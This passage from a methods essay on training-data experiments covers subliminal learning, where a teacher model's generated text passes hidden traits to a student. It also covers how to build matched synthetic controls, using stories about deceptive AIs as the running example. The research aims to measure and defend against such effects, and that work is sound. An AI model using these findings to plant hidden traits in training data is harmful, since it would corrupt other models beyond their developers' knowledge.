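Traits also passed between different models, but much more weakly. In the last row, 774 students exceeded every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 229. The medians include only students that exceeded the controls, so typical transfer was even smaller. Cloud and colleagues tested far fewer students and could easily have missed an effect of this size. The first four rows are for Pythia models. Sharing a model made less difference in the OLMo family, where the median was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for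 a model with different starting weights and a different corpus.

### Disagreement about the mechanism

Researchers disagree on how the trait gets into the text. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced it to divergence tokens, the places where the teacher would choose a different token from the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) reports that leaving these tokens out of the training signal removed the effect. Gisler and colleagues point out that nobody has shown the same is true of paraphrases.

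Tang and colleagues found that number frequencies alone can pass on part of the teacher's bias. They counted how often the biased teacher began its sequences with each number, then replaced all the numbers in ordinary sequences with random ones drawn at those frequencies, so their order contained no information. These random sequences still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Schrodi's and Cloud's groups had earlier found that related changes removed most of the effect in models trained to follow instructions. Perhaps the bias is passed on differently in different kinds of model.

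Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, the model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers at the best setting when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

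Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and still saw the preference pass to the student, so the effect doesn't require LoRA. Training all the weights, as pretraining and midtraining usually do, may therefore not be enough to prevent it. But they tested only one very small model, and the effect might still be weak in a large model trained in the usual way.

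The effect is also hard to test for, because the experimenter has to know which trait to measure. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student's other preferences can change, including ones the teacher was never given, and that testing only for the teacher's trait can miss these changes.

### Synthetic documents against mined passages

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large difference between generated and natural text that was not due to the generation, despite the many artifacts that generation can introduce.

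One experiment tested whether models can apply definitions given in a prompt. Each prompt describes an invented language in which, say, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt gives some example combinations, such as "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and then asks for many big wugs. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example will write "wug-or-um".

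The researchers took SmolLM2-1.7B partway through its pretraining and trained it on another billion tokens. Synthetic documents replaced 3% of the text in one arm, and passages mined from real documents replaced the same share in three others. These passages defined a term and later used it, and in one of the three arms each passage also began with an entry in dictionary format.

| Training text | Share of probability on the copied answer | Right answer written |
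|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | about 84% | 1.3% |
| With mined passages | about 84% | 1.3% |
| With synthetic documents | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The share in the middle column counts only the copied answer and the right one.

The synthetic documents, which the researchers built from templates, had the same form as the test. They defined endings for an invented language, asked for combinations and gave the answers, but used different words and endings from the test. The mined passages had definitions but no questions that required combining them. The two kinds of text also differed in vocabulary, format and author. Yang and colleagues caution that they compared whole training conditions and did not isolate which property of the documents matters.

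In their other experiments, a language model rewrote real passages as exercises that define a label or rule and then ask a question about it. Fine-tuning on these exercises raised accuracy by 17.6 points on TREC, a question-sorting task, when made-up words replaced the usual labels. It did not improve results on the test with invented endings. Artificial text with definitions and questions is not enough to improve results on that test, and the close resemblance between the synthetic documents and the test probably matters a great deal.

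A pair of synthetic sets, used with a smaller model, comes much closer to a matched control. Documents in both sets included questions that required combinations of endings. In one set, the combination appeared nowhere else in the document, while in the other it appeared earlier on a different word. In two runs, the model wrote the right answer 71% and 84% of the time after training on the first set, and 65% and 77% of the time after training on the second. Practice on missing combinations thus made little difference. Because the two sets share their templates and vocabulary, general effects of artificial text cannot confound the comparison. The same approach could test the role of the questions by using documents with the same definitions and examples but no questions.

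### Artifacts in one arm or in both

Let F be the effect of the target factor, and let g₁ and g₂ be the effects of generator artifacts in the slice and in the control. If these effects simply add up, the two models differ by

F + g₁ − g₂

Artifacts that are equally strong in both arms cancel, as in RATE. If people wrote the slice and a model wrote the control, g₁ is zero and nothing cancels g₂. For example, if the control's artifacts lower misbehaviour by 4 points and the target factor raises it by 5, the measured effect is 9 points.

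Using the same generator for both sets makes g₁ and g₂ more similar, but not necessarily equal. Gisler and colleagues used the same model for both teachers and had it paraphrase the same sentences, but a difference in the system prompt was enough to change the students. Likewise, a generator told to write about heinous AIs may leave different traces from one told to write about AIs that bake cakes, even in sentences about neither.

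Using a generator from a different family than the trained model should weaken any hidden traits it passes on. It doesn't protect against habits of wording, which passed easily from Llama and Gemma to Qwen. The risk is highest when a developer has its own model write documents for the next version, especially if the two share a checkpoint.

A model in training might also learn to recognise artificial documents and treat them differently from other text, perhaps as fiction or as training material, though this is still conjecture. The cues exist, since even a simple classifier can often tell which model wrote a text. If the model then gave less weight to the claims in such documents, using the same generator for both arms would not solve the problem. The model would give less weight to the documents in both arms, but only the slice contains the claim under study, so the measured effect would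 shrink. For example, stories about deceptive AIs might seem nearly harmless in an experiment with generated text but do more damage when written by people.

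## Testing the match and separating content from generator

Balance checks test, before any training starts, whether the slice and control have similar distributions of properties other than the target factor. They take very little compute compared with a training run. The simple checks should come first, because a classifier that can tell the sets apart by length is unlikely to learn subtler differences.

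### Length, duplicates, topic and perplexity

The experimenter compares lengths in tokens, using the tokeniser of the model that will train on the text. The whole distribution matters as well as the average. A set that is half 100-token chat logs and half 1,100-token reports has the same average length as a set of 600-token memos, but a model may learn quite different things from the two sets.

The next check is for near-copies, because a set with many of them contains less distinct text than its token count suggests. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for them in samples of a million documents, counting two documents as duplicates if their Jaccard similarity, the share of their combined content that appears in both, reached 0.6. The duplicate rate was 0.8% for generated documents and 0.7% for real ones. A bigger sample gives every document more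 chances to have a near-copy, so the samples from the slice and the control should be the same size.

They trained their generator only on the web corpus it had to imitate, so its output could not carry over patterns from an outside model. Even so, in the larger of two experiments, 3.9% of its documents were badly repetitive and 8.7% contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real documents for each problem. The duplicate check alone would have missed both problems.

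To compare topics, the experimenter uses an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for documents on similar subjects. To test whether the two sets differ by more than chance, the experimenter pools them, assigns the labels "slice" and "control" at random, measures the difference again, and repeats this thousands of times. *ASK-NN* (2026), which compares embeddings of human and AI-written text, found that shuffling the labels reliably kept false alarms at the intended rate, while its original formula did not. Some difference in topic may be unavoidable, since a story about lying is partly about a different subject from a story without lies.

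Perplexity should be measured with the checkpoint that will train on the text. Generated text usually has lower perplexity than human text, which *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) attributes to its simplicity. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty hardly changes the model's weights, so a control with much lower perplexity than the slice may change the model less, even if both have the same number of tokens.

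### Training a classifier to guess the source

A classifier can test for many differences at once, including ones nobody thought to measure. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The experimenter labels the documents by source, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two sets come from the same distribution, accuracy should stay near 50%.

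With n test documents, half from each set, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of

√(1 / (4n))

For 1,000 documents, the standard deviation of accuracy under chance is about 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 56% is 3.8 standard deviations above chance, and a result at least that high would occur less than once in 10,000 tries if the sets were the same. The usual 5% significance threshold is about 52.6%.

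An accuracy below the threshold is weaker evidence, because the test may have been too small. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give the approximate probability that the test detects a real difference. At the 5% level it is

Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(0.25 − ε²) )

where ε is the classifier's true advantage over 50% and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the true accuracy is 52%, a test on 1,000 documents detects the difference only 35% of the time. With 10,000 documents, it does so 99% of the time. A synthetic pipeline produces far more documents than that, so there is little excuse for a small test.

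The formulas assume that the test documents are independent, but documents from a pipeline often aren't. If a pipeline writes several documents about each situation, the classifier can memorise the situations in training and recognise them in the test. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) measured a similar effect with books.

A different problem, called membership inference, is working out whether a model has trained on a given text. Datasets for testing membership inference attacks pair texts that a model saw in training with supposedly similar texts that it did not see. In eight published datasets, simple methods that did not use the model, such as counting words or looking for dates, separated the two groups better than the best published attacks.

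For snippets from books, their word-counting classifier had an AUC of 91.4%. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random text from one group a higher score than a random text from the other, so 50% is chance. When no author appeared in both the training and test sets, the AUC fell to 80.3%, so about a quarter of the classifier's advantage over chance had come from recognising authors. For a synthetic control, the corresponding precaution is to keep all the documents about one situation, from both slice and control, on the same side of the train-test split.

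A match on average can also hide a few very unusual documents. Das and colleagues studied a dataset whose creators had selected image captions so that the training captions were hard to tell apart from the others on average. Some captions still contained giveaway characters, including Russian letters. By looking for such signs, Das and colleagues identified 8.9% of the training captions while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others.

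Overall accuracy is not sensitive to a mismatch confined to a few documents. Suppose 5% of the slice consists of lurid stories with no counterpart in the control, and the rest matches perfectly. The best possible classifier would reach only 52.5%, just under the threshold for 1,000 documents, but those few stories might account for much of the slice's effect. The documents that the classifier labels most confidently are therefore worth reading, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend as a way to find out where two sets differ.

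The classifier also needs testing. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which describes a system for sorting legal communications, trains a classifier to predict the label from surface features of its synthetic data, such as length and the presence of a phrase. The classifier must not do better than it does with shuffled labels. The developers also plant known differences in the data to check that the test can find them. An experimenter could do the same by adding a semicolon to every tenth control document. If the classifier misses the semicolons, its failure to find other differences is weak evidence that the documents match.

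### When the target factor gives the slice away

A classifier can tell the slice from the controls with high accuracy even when the match is good. If every story in the slice contains a lie and no control story does, a good classifier should get close to 100% however well the experimenter matched everything else, because it can detect the difference that the experiment is about.

Masking helps to separate the target factor from unwanted differences. The experimenter replaces the passages that carry the target factor with a neutral marker and trains the classifier on what remains. In the story about Corvin, the marker would cover the denial, the sentence that calls it a lie, and the motive for wiping the logs. The matching passages in the control need markers of the same number and length, or the classifier will learn to tell the texts apart by their markers.

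Suppose accuracy is 97% on the full text and 58% after masking. The deception may account for most of the 97%, but something else still distinguishes the sets. It could be an off-target change, such as tidier punctuation, or a trace of the deception that the mask missed, such as Priya's anger. Kaushik and colleagues ran a similar check on film reviews by deleting the edited words, and some classifiers still scored above chance. The classifier's most confident guesses may show which explanation is right. If they depend on the anger, the mask was too narrow, and if they depend on semicolons, the control needs revising.

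Masking more text makes the test easier to pass, because it can also hide off-target changes inside the masked passages. The experimenter should therefore decide what to mask before seeing any accuracy figures.

Another approach is to give the classifier only sentence lengths, punctuation and common function words, which carry little information about whether anyone lied. *Narrow Decision Models* has a more targeted version for features legitimately related to a label. Among examples that share such a feature, metadata alone must not predict the label, while the text still can. For synthetic stories, the experimenter could likewise compare only documents with the same situation and format, and check that surface features do not reveal which ones contain a lie.

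### Why a separate check for style is unreliable

A classifier trained to recognise style will often use content instead, which makes it hard to measure the two separately and confirm that the slice and its control share a style.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, demonstrated this with English translations of the Bible, which express the same passages in different styles. They trained classifiers to identify the translation and varied how many passages the translations had in common. Their measure of overlap is

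α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where C is the passage and S is the translation. H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation, and I(C; S) is the part of it that knowing the passage would remove. At α = 0, each passage appears in only one translation, so a classifier can succeed on content alone. At α = 1, every passage appears in every translation and content is no help.

The table gives accuracy with two translations.

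| Overlap in training | Test with no overlap | Test with full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.4 | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.7% |

The classifier in the top row looks like the best of the three in an ordinary test, but it learned almost nothing about style. The bottom row shows that the stylistic differences were learnable, but a classifier learned them only when the training data contained no easier cue.

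A control made by rewriting the slice overlaps with it almost completely in content, so a classifier trained to tell the two apart has to rely on style or the target factor. A control written from scratch can also differ from the slice in subject matter. If the deceptive AIs work in offices and the neutral ones on ships, the classifier will learn to separate the sets by setting, and its accuracy will be little evidence of whether the generator changed its style. Writing both sets about the same situations improves the match and makes the test more informative.

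Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, found the same problem with individual authors. They trained a classifier to identify which of about 200 researchers wrote the abstract of an AI paper. It was right for 53.2% of real abstracts, compared with 0.5% for guessing. They then had a language model write abstracts from outlines of the same papers, with no information about the authors. The classifier still identified the paper's author for 31.0% of these abstracts.

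So text without the author's style was enough for more than half of the classifier's accuracy. Popp and colleagues warn that neither this share nor the remaining 22.2 points isolates content or style. The outlines came from the authors' own papers, and some characteristic vocabulary may have survived. When the model imitated an author's style in abstracts of other people's papers, the classifier chose that author only 0.3% of the time. Either the model failed to carry the style over to new topics, or the classifier couldn't recognise it there.

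Style embeddings, which are supposed to represent how a text is written regardless of its subject, have the same weakness. Wibisono and Wang tested two of them on simple reviews that praised or criticised a food or a drink. A classifier using the embeddings could tell food reviews from drink reviews with 96 to 97% accuracy.

They then trained their own system to split a text's embedding into a content part and a style part. The training used texts with the same content, texts with the same style, and a requirement that the two parts together reproduce the original. The system worked almost perfectly on the simple reviews. The content part revealed the item every time but the adjectives only 53% of the time, and the style part did the reverse.

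The system failed on 20,000 news headlines. A language model had written the training examples of "same style", mostly by keeping the grammar and changing the subject to university life, so the system learned to treat grammar as style. When asked to rewrite a headline about West Australians boasting of their lettuce in another style, it produced "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians." It did better on short restaurant reviews, usually keeping the restaurant and the dish. But when it rewrote a complaint about oversalted chicken in 100 other styles, the rewrites were positive in sentiment on average.

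Wibisono and Wang call a change a bundled policy if it shifts other properties along with the intended one. Current methods seem to separate style from content reliably only in artificial text, where this is rarely needed. Holding the content fixed and changing who writes it is more reliable.

### Writing new questions for an old benchmark

Researchers who evaluate language models also need new text that matches old text. Once a benchmark is public, its questions may end up in training data, which may raise scores without improving ability. A fair comparison needs new questions that could have come from the same source.

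Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, call such a set a retro-holdout. They wrote one for the misconceptions category of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong. They used no language model to write the questions, so that no generator artifacts could affect the result. The new set had to pass four tests:

- **Difficulty:** three models that predate the benchmark scored within 1.2 to 3.3 points of their original scores on the new questions, well within the margin of error.
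- **Embeddings:** a shuffling test compared how similar the questions in each set were to one another. The new set passed narrowly, with a p-value of 6.7% against a threshold of 5%.
- **Classifier:** BERT told old questions from new ones with 53.7% accuracy, give or take 3.3 points.
- **People:** participants saw three questions at a time and tried to pick the new one. They succeeded in 31.3% of 230 attempts, where guessing would give 33.3%.

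Haimes and colleagues then compared the scores of 20 more recent models on the two sets. Some scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions. The four tests make it hard to attribute this drop to the new questions being harder or different in kind, but they don't rule that out, since BERT's true accuracy could well have been 55% or more.

These tests are hard to pass. Another team had written GSM1k, a new version of the mathematics benchmark GSM8k, and used several human checks to make it similar to the original. When Haimes and colleagues applied their tests to the 50 published GSM1k questions, the classifier distinguished them from GSM8k questions slightly but significantly better than chance.

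Their advice on getting a set to pass would also suit a matched control. They first tried software that highlights the words a classifier relies on, but it often highlighted the full stops. They found it more useful to compare how often single words and two-word phrases occurred in each set. They also recommend copying the mistakes in the original at about the same rate, whereas a language model corrects them when it rewrites a document.

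In the counterpart to the difficulty test, models that have trained on neither the slice nor the control should predict both equally well, apart from any effect of the target factor. It is best to use models of varying ability. Haimes and colleagues point out that a young child might score the same on two mathematics exams, even if only one includes university questions, because the child can't answer the hard questions on either.

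Repeatedly revising a set against the same classifier until it passes may only fit the set to that classifier. A final test with a different classifier and documents not used in the revisions would guard against this.

### Generated stand-ins for an author's own writing

Zhao and colleagues worked on a problem even closer to making a synthetic control. Dataset inference is a method for showing that a model was trained on a particular collection of text, such as a writer's blog. It compares how the model responds to the collection with how it responds to similar text it can't have seen. Few writers have enough unpublished text for this, so Zhao and colleagues generated the comparison text.

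They first showed that the method tolerates little mismatch. They randomly divided a single blogger's posts, fine-tuned a model on one part, and tested two unseen parts against each other. A classifier could barely tell these two parts apart (AUC of 52.0 to 58.6%), yet in all five versions of the test, dataset inference falsely indicated that the model had trained on one of them (p ≤ 0.002). The method was apparently detecting ordinary differences between blog posts.

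They next compared four ways to generate the missing text. The table gives the AUC of two classifiers at distinguishing the generated text from the original. One classifier only counted words, and the other used a small GPT-2 architecture.

| Source of the generated text | Word counts | GPT-2 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, paraphrasing | 76.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4, completing a text | 79.2% | 99.2% |
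| A model trained to prefer human text | 50.2% | 58.9% |
| A model fine-tuned on the author, completing short passages | 50.0% | 52.2% |

The paraphrases were almost perfectly recognisable, partly because GPT-4 overused words like "remarkable" and "moreover". The third row shows how a weak test can mislead, since someone who had only counted words would have called that match perfect.

In the best method, Zhao and colleagues cut the documents into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on some of them. They then gave the model the first half of each remaining passage, had it write a new second half, and compared that with the real one. Both second halves follow the same opening, so they share a topic and start at the same point in the sentence.

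An AUC of 52.2% is still enough to mislead dataset inference, so the method corrects for it by comparing two classifiers. Both try to tell real from generated text, but one uses only the text and the other also uses the suspect model's responses to it, such as perplexity. Any advantage of the second classifier must come from those responses. Adding them raised AUC from 53.8% to 55.6% (p = 0.01) for blog posts the model had trained on, and from 53.8% to 53.9% (p = 0.13) for posts it had not. The method also gave the right answer for all 16 types of text tested from the Pile, a public training corpus, both for text the model had seen and for text it hadn't.

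The correction works only if the match is already close. With GPT-4's paraphrases, the method failed to recognise text that the model had trained on, because the difference between human and generated text masked the effect of training. Without the correction, even the best generated text led to false accusations.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a simpler correction for tabular models. It repeats the test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. Any effect found in the blind model must come from the data being tested, so only the excess in the suspect model counts.

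Neither correction fully solves the problem for a training data intervention. In dataset inference, the mismatch is in the text and the evidence of training is in the model's responses, so a second classifier or a blind model can measure the mismatch separately. In an intervention, the target factor and the generator artifacts are both in the text, and both affect the model through training. The most direct way to measure the artifacts' effect is to train one model on text that has the artifacts but not the factor, and compare it with a model trained on text that has neither.

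The completion method does not carry over directly either. A generator fine-tuned on stories about deceptive AIs will write more stories about deceptive AIs. To produce controls, the generator would have to be fine-tuned on human-written stories of the same kind without deception, and it would have to write whole documents rather than fragments. Nobody seems to have made a control this way yet, but the method should produce text much closer to human writing than a prompted chat model does.

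### Crossing origin with the target factor

A two-by-two design separately varies the text's origin (human or generated) and the target factor (present or absent), which gives four arms. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Origin of the text | Factor present | Factor absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Generated | 36% | 28% | 8 points |

Deception raises the rate of misbehaviour by 12 points in human text and 8 points in generated text. An experimenter who trained only on the human stories with deception and the generated neutral ones would compare 30% with 28% and find an effect of 2 points. With a normal amount of noise, that would look like no effect.

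The misleading comparison combines two effects:

30 − 28 = (30 − 18) − (28 − 18) = 12 − 10 = 2

The change from human to generated neutral text raises misbehaviour by 10 points, which hides most of the effect of deception.

The 4-point difference between the 12 and the 8 is the interaction, which means that the effect of deception depends on the source of the text. Perhaps the generator's neutral stories are already rather ominous, so an explicit lie adds less, or perhaps text has less effect on the model when the model can detect that it is artificial.

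Some of the interaction may be due to the scale, because a model that already misbehaves 28% of the time has less room to get worse than one at 18%. Domingues and colleagues measured their shifts as a share of the remaining room. On that measure, the effects here are 0.15 for human text and 0.11 for generated text, so they are closer together but still unequal.

With an interaction this large, deception has no single effect to report. The 12-point effect is relevant to a developer deciding whether to filter human stories from a web corpus, and the 8-point effect to one worried about synthetic training documents. The 10-point average is the effect in a corpus with equal amounts of both, which may not match any real corpus.

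The human text without the factor is usually the hardest of the four sets to get, and the three-arm rewriting design omits it. To get it, experimenters can edit some of the slice by hand, or search for existing human documents with similar embeddings and no deception. Either way, they should also run the balance checks on the two human sets, since documents can differ in other ways even when humans wrote all of them.

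The two rows need matching too. If the generator rewrites the human stories, both rows have the same plots and differ because of the rewriting. If it invents new stories, the plots differ too. The 12 and 8 points would still be valid, but the interaction could mean that deception matters more in some plots than in others.

### Using several generators

The 8 points come from one generator, and another might give 11 or 3. An experimenter who wants a result about generated text in general needs several generators, preferably from different families and not all related to the model being trained.

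Each generator has to write equal amounts of deceptive and neutral stories, just as the same model served as both the biased and the neutral teacher in Gisler and colleagues' experiment. If one model wrote most of the deceptive stories and another most of the neutral ones, the effect of the content would again be confounded with the effect of the generator.

Mixing documents from all the generators in each arm takes no additional training runs and makes the result less dependent on the quirks of any one generator, but it can't show whether the effect differs between generators. To learn that, the experimenter has to train a separate pair of arms for each generator and compare the deceptive and neutral arms within each pair before averaging.

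### Training runs and seeds

Four arms cost twice as much as two, before counting repeats. If misbehaviour rates are about as noisy as the scores in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where an effect of 6.3 points called for about 11 seeds per arm, the invented effects would need these numbers:

| Quantity | Size | Seeds per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in human text | 12 points | 3 |
| Effect in generated text | 8 points | 7 |
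| Average effect | 10 points | 2 or 3 |
| Interaction | 4 points | about 55 |

The average effect takes fewer runs to estimate because all four arms contribute to it. Measuring the interaction properly would take about 220 training runs, because it is small and is a difference between two differences, which doubles the variance. An experiment with 7 seeds per arm, or 28 runs, would be likely to detect only an interaction of around 11 points or more. If it finds no significant interaction, the effect could still be quite different in human and generated text.

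Giving each of three generators its own deceptive and neutral arms need not add many runs. With 3 seeds in each of these six arms and 7 in each of the two human-text arms, the total is 32 runs. Nine runs use deceptive generated text and nine use neutral generated text. That is enough to measure the average effect across generators, and could be enough to detect one whose results differ greatly from the others', but not to rank the three.

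Even 28 runs are too many for most pretraining experiments. Yang, Zhang and colleagues needed about 11,000 hours on a TPU, Google's AI chip, to train a three-billion-parameter model once on 200 billion tokens. Training it 28 times would take more than 300,000 hours. Tice and colleagues spent $35,000 on each of their runs, so 28 of those would cost nearly a million dollars.

Starting every arm from one shared checkpoint and adding the documents in midtraining or fine-tuning takes far less compute. But the seeds then capture only the randomness of the later stage, so the result may be specific to that checkpoint. Another way to save compute is to run the full design on a small model and then train only the most informative pair of arms on a large one. This works only if the generator's effect is similar at both sizes, but O'Brien and colleagues' results for benign and unsafe documents changed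 considerably between models of the same family.
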